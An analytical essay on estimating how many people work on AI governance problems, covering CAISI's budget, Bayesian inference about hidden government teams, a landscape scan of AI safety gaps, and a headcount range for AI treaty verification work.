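An analyst who can't count a team directly can look for things that a team needs or leaves behind.

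| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | A rough limit on a team's size | Posts may be empty, and one budget line may cover many tasks |
| Procurement notices | Equipment or expertise that an agency is buying | A contractor may do the work, and agencies need not advertise secret purchases |
| Vacancies | New teams and missing skills | An advert may stay online after a hiring freeze |
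| Testimony | Officials' own account of tasks and shortages | Officials may be asking for money or defending a record |
| Audit reports | Independent figures on staff and results | Figures may be years old or omit secret programmes |
| Information requests | Documents that nobody chose to publish | A refusal may protect a large programme or a trivial memo |
| Former officials | What a team actually did | Their knowledge dates, and some have a grievance |

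Even public budgets need careful reading. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, whereas Transformer puts it at about $15 million. Both can be right because Transformer includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. At 80,000 Hours' rate of $100,000 a person, $15 million would pay for 150 people, but the real number must be lower because CAISI has other costs, such as computing. The two outlets' comparisons with Britain's AISI also agree fairly well. The Associated Press' figure of an eighth implies that AISI has about $80 million, and Transformer's "almost six times" implies a little under $90 million.

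A budget can show how many people an office may employ without showing how many of them work on AI. According to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026), the budget of the White House science office states how many full-time-equivalent positions Congress has authorized, but Congress generally doesn't divide the money by activity.

Job postings can also reveal people whom a staff page would miss. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to apply for federal jobs or to become guest researchers. A guest researcher may stay on a university's staff page while working for the government, so a headcount map could assign that person to the wrong organization or count the same work twice.

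Testimony is most informative when officials admit a shortage. In January 2026, the director of the White House science office told Congress that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). He could have had political reasons for agreeing with the congressman who asked, but his statement is still better evidence than a think tank's opinion, because he knew what the administration wanted CAISI to do.

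Oversight bodies sometimes publish totals about work whose contents stay secret. Galison took his count of classification acts from one such body, which also reported that 4,132 officials had the authority to classify information. Such totals may not be available for the new classified tests. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, the order requires no unclassified report to Congress, gives no role to the government's main auditor, and leaves no way to get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. An analyst may have more success asking for organization charts and job descriptions, since these are less sensitive than results.

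Much of what outsiders know about CAISI's troubles comes from anonymous sources. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been instructed to report informally to the White House, and the *Journal* relied on people familiar with the matter. Such sources may know a great deal, but some probably wanted to help one side, because agencies were fighting over who would control the tests. An analyst should never ask former officials for secrets, but can more safely ask them whether a planned project would be a good use of two people's time. If several say no, their answer is worth taking seriously.

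A finished product can also contain clues to the work behind it. Outside researchers worked out several of IBM's design rules for DES by studying the cipher itself, years before Coppersmith published them. The AI equivalent might be a system card that lists weaknesses found by a government tester. Here too, the absence of clues is weak evidence that no work was done. Transformer found several weaknesses credited to AISI in recent OpenAI and Anthropic system cards and none credited to CAISI, although CAISI had been testing models throughout.

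### When a search finds nothing

Suppose that an analyst wants to know whether a government has a team on treaty verification and puts the chance at 50% before looking. Such a team would have a 60% chance of leaving no trace that the analyst could find. If there is no team, there is certainly no trace. The analyst searches and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a team exists is now

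(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 37.5%.

For example, suppose 50 of 100 governments have a team, and 30 of those teams leave no public trace. The analyst finds nothing for 80 governments, made up of the 50 without a team and the 30 whose teams left no trace.

The search has lowered the probability, but not by much. How far it falls depends on how visible such a team would normally be:

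| Chance that a team would leave no trace | Probability that a team exists after a fruitless search |
|---|---|
| 10% (an ordinary civilian office) | 9% |
| 60% | 37.5% |
| 95% (a classified programme) | 49% |

For a classified programme, a fruitless search is therefore almost no evidence that a team doesn't exist, however long the search took. A second, independent search with the same 60% chance of missing a team would lower the 37.5% to about 26%. But the searches are seldom independent, because an agency that avoids advertising its vacancies will probably avoid public tenders too.

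A trace can also appear in the public record when no real team exists, as when a government announces a programme and then hires hardly anyone. If there is a 10% chance of finding such a false trace where there is no real team, finding a trace raises the probability that a team exists from 50% to 80%.

These probabilities translate into an estimate of what another worker would add. Suppose that five people outside government work on the problem and that a hidden team, if it exists, has 20. Under the logarithmic model, the next worker adds k/5 if there is no hidden team and k/25 if there is one. With a 37.5% chance of a hidden team, the expected value is

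0.625 × k/5 + 0.375 × k/25 = 0.14k,

which is 70% of the 0.2k that the analyst would get by ignoring hidden work. An analyst who averaged the headcounts instead would get 12.5 people and a value of 0.08k, which is too low. The average has to be taken over the values, because most of the expected good comes from the case in which nobody else is working on the problem.

### Assuming that the government has it in hand

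Knowing how much governments hide can lead people to assume, wrongly, that officials must already be dealing with any important problem. CAISI, for example, was responsible for testing the most advanced models and had some of the best technical staff in Washington. Yet Transformer reports that it played only a peripheral part when the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models in 2026, and its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. It also lost one director within days and another within months, and the Associated Press found it still without a permanent one. The think tank IFP considers its $15 million budget too small for what the government has asked it to do.

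A government can assign several teams to one task and none to another. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has asked who will be responsible for the classified tests, since three agencies share the job of setting them up. The classified process covers only what models can do in cyberattacks, so even hundreds of people building it would not be working on liability law or treaty inspections.

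An agency can also work on the right problem and miss the part that outsiders need. Schneier (1998) argued in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ discovered the mathematics of public-key cryptography without understanding its importance. Armies distribute keys through a chain of command, so their cryptographers had little reason to consider strangers doing business with one another. They did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The first military device to use public-key cryptography appeared in the 1980s, long after academics had explained the technology publicly.

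The size and secrecy of a government should affect only the analyst's starting probability that a team is working on a task. That probability might be 95% for a task that an executive order has assigned to a named agency, and 5% for drafting a windfall clause for a company's charter. If a team probably exists, the analyst then needs to find out whether the agency has filled the posts and whether anyone with power listens to the staff.

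### Why outside work may still be needed

Outside work can be worth doing even when a large, competent team is working on the same problem in secret, because outsiders often can't use that team's results. If Diffie and Hellman had learned that GCHQ already had their idea and dropped it, the public might have waited until 1997 for a technique that now protects banking and online shopping. Senator Ted Budd (2026) made a similar argument in a June letter to the White House, asking officials to let CAISI publish its research where possible because open findings help other researchers and companies test models.

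Outsiders can also check insiders' work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres with government contracts and secure facilities act as assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but they do depend on the government, and the extra stage would take time. DES shows why such checks matter. Its designers' silence left the public wondering whether it had a trap door, and only open research showed how well the cipher resisted the attack.

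Other governments are a third group of users. A government negotiating an AI treaty can't rely on an inspection method that only its rival understands, so someone has to develop a method that both sides can examine. Other governments also may not trust an American testing body whose tasks, according to NIST, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad.

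All this can go into the model as a discount on the hidden team. Let s be the share of its work that serves the same purpose as the outsiders' work. With five outsiders and 20 hidden staff, the next outsider adds

k ÷ (5 + 20s).

If the hidden team does exactly what the outsiders would do and shares the results with everyone who needs them, s is 1 and the next worker adds k/25. If a quarter of its work is useful to outsiders, the next worker adds k/10. If none of it is useful to them, the next worker adds k/5, the same as if the team did not exist.

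Publishing work on some subjects is dangerous. IBM's team kept differential cryptanalysis secret because it worked against many ciphers, and a detailed public test of how well AI models can attack power stations might also teach attackers something. An outsider who wants to work on these tests may do more good by joining the government team, if it will accept them, or by choosing a part of the problem that is safe to publish, such as how agencies should report their results to Congress.

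## Combining the evidence and judging whether an empty area needs people

Funders and job seekers usually have a few months to decide, so they can't apply every method in full. Many rely on a landscape scan, a time-limited review that combines counts, lists and conversations to recommend neglected projects in a field. Rethink Priorities commissioned one from the researcher Michael Dickens, who was unusually open about how he reached his conclusions.

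### The Dickens scan

Rethink Priorities asked for a broad review of AI safety and governance. Dickens (2025), in *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps*, explains that he narrowed the search early to two areas where he thought he could find good projects: advocacy about existential risk from AI, and making advanced AI go well for animals. He spent three months on the work. According to the summary, which Rethink Priorities wrote, the scan covered 34 areas of interest and 77 organizations. The four projects he recommended all come from his two chosen areas:

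- talking to policymakers about existential risk from AI
- writing legislation to reduce that risk
- persuading AI companies to train models that take animal welfare into account
- developing or testing plans to protect animals once AI has transformed society

His conclusions rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Conclusion | Main support |
|---|---|
| Policy research has far more people than advocacy | Green-Lowe's count |
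| Technical research has more people and money than policy | A tally by an AI tool, and his own impression |
| Few people write legislation on AI risk | Three organizations he could name, and one conversation |
| AI companies would listen to requests about animal welfare | Conversations with people at AI companies |
| Projects should pay off within a few years | Other people's forecasts, which he sums up as a 25–75% chance of transformative AI within five years |
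| An extra dollar does more for animals than for AI safety | An assumed 20% chance that AI aligned with human values would still be bad for animals |

Dickens made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into research and advocacy. He asked ChatGPT's research tool for a tally, and it found about twice as many people in research as in policy, with twice the budget. He noticed that it had miscounted some things and left out independent researchers. Most of the work it counted as policy was unrelated to existential risk, or was research rather than advocacy. He reasonably concluded that the true ratio of research to advocacy was higher than 2 to 1, but the tally has too many errors to show how much higher.

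Through conversations, Dickens learned facts that no public count contains. Draft bills often go unpublished, so he asked someone who had helped write AI legislation. That person said few people were doing it and wished there were more. One contact may know only one circle of drafters, but the answer is consistent with Green-Lowe's catalogue of policies without a drafter. Dickens chose the project about training AI models after roughly a week of research, which he spent mostly talking to people who had studied the subject for longer. People at AI companies told him that getting a company's attention was not too difficult, and he reports that one leading company already used an animal welfare benchmark.

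The case for animals depends most on assumptions. Dickens supposes that AI aligned with human values has an 80% chance of being good for animals, leaving a 20% chance of a bad outcome. He argues that an extra dollar does more for this problem than for AI safety because the problem receives much less than 20% as much funding. With the summary's figure of less than 5%, the advantage is at least fourfold (0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4). But this assumes the two problems are equally tractable. If the same proportional increase in funding solved only a quarter as much of the animal problem, a fourfold advantage would disappear.

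Dickens says he did not look for gaps in technical research because he thought others were better placed to find them. He did not work out which policies are best, and he knew too little about China to recommend anything there. He left out the welfare of digital minds, misuse of AI and several other problems, although he believed that some enormous issues had only one person in the world working on them. He admits that this decision deserved much more attention than he gave it. He has no background in policy, and he spent only an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral dissertation. He expects that one or two ideas from his longer list belong in the top four, but he doesn't know which.

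A reader can therefore treat his recommendations as leads, but a topic's absence from them isn't evidence that it has enough people. Another scan, BlueDot's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy*, supports the lead on advocacy. It drew on conversations with about 30 people, mainly in the UK. Both scans relied on people who already work on AI safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

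Dickens ranked work on standards low because he doubted that a lack of standards was holding up regulation. A reader who serves on an OECD working group on AI disagreed, replying that large companies pay people to sit in standards bodies full-time, while AI safety has a few people who fit it in around other jobs. The reader added that the same exhausted people came to every meeting. Both may be right, since Dickens was judging how much good more standards would do and the reader was describing how few people take part.

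### Treaty verification, method by method

A narrower problem allows a more thorough check. For example, a count of people working on how to verify that states comply with an agreement limiting AI training should include those who design devices, procedures or institutions for this purpose. It should leave out people who secure chips for other reasons, decide where the limits should be, or work on US-China relations in general.

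Verification has appeared on lists of open problems since Dafoe's agenda of 2018. One of the most detailed lists comes from a RAND working paper. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start with a state that declares how it uses its large AI data centres. Inspectors then have four things to check:

1. The declared models and their outputs came from the declared data and code.
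2. The models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires.
3. The declared work accounts for all the computing done in known data centres.
4. The state has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to make these checks: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Their table of selected challenges lists 11 tasks for the first three methods, which are technical, and none for the other three. The lack of listed tasks does not show that whistleblowing and interviews need no more work, because the paper filtered the list and kept to unclassified material. It also rates the effectiveness of all three non-technical methods as unclear.

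Counting the names on reports is a convenient way to start a headcount of people working on verification of international AI agreements. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has two authors, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) has 27, Baker's paper has five, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) has 12. The total is 46, but Scher also worked on Harack's report, and Miles Brundage worked on both Harack's and Baker's, which leaves 44 different people.

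Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley that included people who build things. About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits met there to plan verification equipment. Cankaya names nine of them, and only Gabriel Kulp is among the four reports' 44 authors. Together, the workshop and the reports would include about 52 people if all of the roughly 31 unnamed participants had also written for the reports, and about 83 if none had.

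The overlap is too small to use the formula from ecology. With one match between a list of nine names and a list of 44, the formula would estimate 396 people, and a second match would halve that.

Some relevant people would not turn up in a search for AI organizations. Uppsala University (2026) held a two-day event in April where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students analysed data on past agreements. The university's *Who Watches?* draws lessons for AI from the same kind of data. In agreements between two parties, 58 of 61 verification mechanisms relied on the parties inspecting each other. Most of the 60 participants probably shouldn't count as working on AI, but they would be good recruits.

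The expert surveys help little with the headcount. O'Brien and colleagues excluded policy. Saeri and colleagues asked about harms rather than remedies, though the experts rated an AI race as highly severe, which is a reason to think verification matters. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, but only to find errors and answer technical questions.

Funders want this work. Coefficient Giving's governance team listed verification technology as a gap in late 2025, and Longview has published a request for proposals on verification hardware. Demand from policy experts is growing too. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, makes verification technology one of seven areas in which the American government should prepare. Cankaya still describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money. He works in the field and is trying to recruit, so a funder should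 check his description against the count.

There are few signs of government work. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes AI chips as promising to monitor because they are physical and measurable, and few companies have enough of them. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton urges the British government to join existing projects before launching its own, which suggests that the government had no public programme. The writer runs Amodo, a company that develops verification technology, and declares an interest.

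The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to lead to comprehensive governance, though one thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff. Those staff would handle incident reports, so they fall outside the count. A classified team could still exist, especially since national intelligence is one of Baker's six methods.

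### From names to a range

Most people on these lists also do other work, and nobody has published how they divide their time. A contributor to a report with 27 authors may have spent a few weeks on it, while an engineer at a verification company may do nothing else. The estimate therefore needs some assumptions:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People in the two sources | 52 | 83 |
| Average share of their time | 25% | 50% |
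| FTEs among them | 13 | 42 |
| FTEs who work publicly but appear in neither source | 0 | 42 |
| FTEs in governments and companies that publish nothing | 0 | 65 |
| Total | 13 | 149 |

A fair estimate is 15 to 150 FTEs in late November 2026, with about 80% confidence. That confidence level is a judgement, since nobody drew a random sample. If the range is wrong, the true number is more likely above 150 than below 15, because one classified programme could employ more people than the whole public field.

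The two ends of the range lead to opposite advice. Suppose another area has 60 people and the same k, the constant for importance and tractability in the logarithmic model. The next worker does four times as much good in verification as in that area if verification has 15 people, but only 40% as much if it has 150. At the low end, Baker's 11 technical tasks would have fewer than 1.5 people each on average, even if nobody worked on whistleblowing, inspections or law. At the high end, they could have more than 13 each.

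The high end is less discouraging if the hidden staff serve only their own government. If only a quarter of their work is useful to others, the 65 hidden FTEs count as about 16, and the total falls to 100. An additional worker in verification then does 60% as much good as one in the other area.

Some advice holds across the whole range because it concerns particular skills. Cankaya wants engineers who work with reprogrammable chips and data centre networks, veterans of treaty verification, and people who know the Chinese AI industry. The workshop's participants found essentially no treaty-oriented verification community in mainland China. Even a field of 150 could lack all these skills if most of its members were policy researchers in Britain and America. The true figure matters more to a policy researcher thinking of joining.

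Estimates of how much of their time people spend on verification are among the easiest inputs to improve. An analyst could ask lead authors they know to name the people who spend at least half their time on it, and the answers would probably narrow the range more than another week of searching.

### When an area should stay empty

An area with only 15 people may have enough if adding more would achieve little. An area can also be empty because people examined it and moved on, which should happen with most ideas in a good pipeline.

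War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* gives a reason to fear that verification is partly intractable. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but deciding how much doubt to accept was political. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. AI inspections could face a worse version of this problem, because closer checks reveal more secrets, measures to protect those secrets leave more doubt, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand closer checks.

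The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes itself as cautiously optimistic, though it doubts that industry alone will reach the level of security that states demand. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but many of the devices needed don't exist yet. Hiring more engineers makes sense if the main obstacle is technical, but may add almost nothing if the obstacle is how much risk a president will accept. Participants at the Berkeley workshop disagreed on how far working equipment would change leaders' minds.

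An unsure funder can pay for a small trial before building a whole team. The workshop's participants discussed demonstrations made partly from ordinary commercial parts, which would cost far less than new chips. The funder should decide in advance what result would end the project, because a team that has spent a year on a problem will rarely recommend shutting itself down.

Some areas should stay empty because the work could do harm. According to Baker and colleagues, careless verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power. Dickens thinks warnings about the importance of AI have backfired by persuading some people to start AI companies and others to call for a race with China. In the logarithmic model, harmful work has a negative k, and dividing k by a small headcount makes the expected damage larger, so the emptiest area on a map can be the worst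 one to enter.

Suppose a project has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 30 units of harm. Its expected value is 7 − 9 = −2, so nobody should start it, however few people are working on it. If safeguards could reduce the harm to 10 units, the expected value would rise to 7 − 3 = 4. The area would then need people to design the safeguards first. As safeguards for verification, Baker and colleagues suggest limiting checks to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

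### Questions that can wait

A problem can also be important, tractable and almost empty and still not need people yet. The essay *Which questions can’t we punt?* makes this argument for AI strategy research, which tries to work out how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI:

1. The field has more open questions than its researchers have time to answer.
2. At some point AI systems will greatly increase how much strategy research people can do.
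3. Research done today may then turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before that point or improves the AI assistance itself.
4. Researchers should therefore start with questions that bear on decisions people will face before then.

The essay puts the cut-off a month or two after the field's research capacity reaches 100 times today's level, enough to do a year of its present work in less than four days. The essay's guess is that capacity will reach that level in about five years, but it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15.

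On this view, importance and past neglect are not enough to justify working on a question. For issues that arise late in AI development, the essay recommends postponing a question unless someone can show that it is timely. It would mostly postpone work on rules for dividing up space, legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents, and the exact terms of deals with AI systems.

It also makes several exceptions. Researchers should still ask when an issue is likely to arise, since the decision to wait depends on the answer. They should also study early choices that will be hard to reverse. Some new concepts are worth developing now because they may take years to work out, or because AI may be slow to learn that kind of thinking. Forming coalitions early is another exception, because they may last. Nearly every question also deserves a little analysis now, in case postponing it is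 a mistake.

A simple calculation helps show when waiting should outweigh neglect. Let q be the chance that people need an answer before the cut-off, and assume that today's research is worth a hundredth as much if they need it later. The value of working on the question now is then multiplied by

q + (1 − q) ÷ 100.

This comes to about 0.60 for an urgent question with q = 60% and about 0.11 for a less urgent one with q = 10%. If both have the same k, but 50 people work on the urgent question and five on the less urgent one, the next worker adds about 0.012k to the urgent question and 0.022k to the less urgent one. The less urgent question is still the better choice because so few people work on it. If its q fell to 1%, the next worker would add only about 0.004k, and work on it should wait. The essay's argument is therefore most convincing for questions that will almost certainly come up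 late.

One serious objection is that the promised AI assistance may be untrustworthy. Dickens says that every major plan he knows of for aligning AI with human intentions relies on AI for help, and that he would want a fallback even if he were 90% confident this would work. The same applies to postponed governance questions, because if AI advice proved unreliable, nobody would have prepared an alternative. The essay partly agrees, warning that early systems could bury researchers in convincing nonsense.

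Another objection is that governance often needs things other than research. A treaty needs tested equipment, trained inspectors and some trust between governments, and 100 times as much analysis won't produce these in a week. The exceptions for lasting coalitions and irreversible choices answer part of this objection. If they answer all of it, they exempt so much of AI governance that the rule is of little use.

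The timing is also uncertain. Someone who postpones a question because they expect help within 18 months may wait 15 years. If AI improved very suddenly, superintelligence could arrive before anyone had used the extra research capacity. The essay sets this case aside.

Dickens used similar reasoning when he dropped digital minds and related problems. He argued that starting now has little benefit if advanced AI can help solve them, and that there is too little time if it can't. He recognized that the problems might be solvable in time only if people start now, but dismissed this case as unlikely without much thought. He leaned towards slowing AI development instead, whereas the essay's approach would be to look for the parts of each problem that matter early.

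They also disagree about policy research. Dickens thinks people know enough about regulating AI to put advocacy first, while the essay rejects the idea that strategy for the next few years is settled. Both plan for AI to advance quickly, yet they would send the next worker to different jobs.

Much of the work on verification can't wait, because engineers have to design, build and install the equipment, then let others try to defeat it, and a crisis could push governments into negotiations before that work is finished. The voting rules of a permanent inspection agency are less urgent, though Uppsala University recommends laying the groundwork for an international body now, while giving priority to government oversight of AI laboratories under bilateral agreements.

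### Expiry dates and duplicated work

Reporting a gap can make the finding out of date, because several readers may start filling it without knowing about one another. Something close to this happened with overviews of treaty verification. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* appeared in September 2024. One of its authors mentioned in the forum post announcing it that at least two other groups were planning reports on the same subject. MIRI's report came out that November, and Harack's and Baker's followed in July 2025. An outsider who had found the field nearly empty in the summer of 2024 and spent a year writing an overview would have finished at about the same time as Harack and Baker.

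These groups knew at least something of one another's work, since Brundage contributed to both July reports. Some of the overlap was also useful. Baker and colleagues wrote their report because earlier papers had not explained how to combine the methods or put some of them into practice. A newcomer without contacts in these groups is more likely to repeat what others are doing.

Suppose that 200 people read that nobody is working on a problem, and each has a 2% chance of starting a project on it. On average four will start, and the chance that at least two do is 91%. But if each person assumes that someone else will act, and their chance of starting falls to 0.2%, there is a 67% chance that nobody starts. The same announcement can therefore lead to several projects or none, and a reader can't tell which without contacting others.

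A crowd of newcomers is still useful, but each adds less than expected. Suppose an area has five people and ten more join at once, each expecting to add k/5. Together they expect to add 2k, but under the logarithmic model they add k · ln(15 ÷ 5), or about 1.1k.

Findings also become outdated because the world changes. In January 2025, LintzA argued in *The Game Board has been Flipped* that the events of a few months, including Trump's return to office and progress at the Chinese company DeepSeek, had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. When Dickens published his scan that September, he saw little political will for an international treaty. A year later, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to regular talks on advanced AI. Experts expect little from the talks, but even a small rise in the chance of an agreement makes verification more valuable.

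Each finding should therefore state its date, the boundary of the problem, a range in FTEs, and the events that would prompt a new check. The entry for verification might read "15 to 150 FTEs, 80% confidence, late November 2026; to be checked again if a government announces a verification programme, Longview publishes its grants, or the US-China talks turn to limits on training." A job seeker should check before starting to retrain and again before applying for jobs.

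Small areas need checking more often. If a new company hires 15 people, the value of the next worker falls by half in a field of 15, but by only 9% in a field of 150.

A shared register of current projects would prevent some duplication, but someone would have to maintain it. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) found that even research on AI and cybersecurity, a much better-known subject, has no shared map of what funders support and where the biggest gaps are. Without a register, people who want to work on a published gap should first write to whoever published it and ask who else has been in touch.
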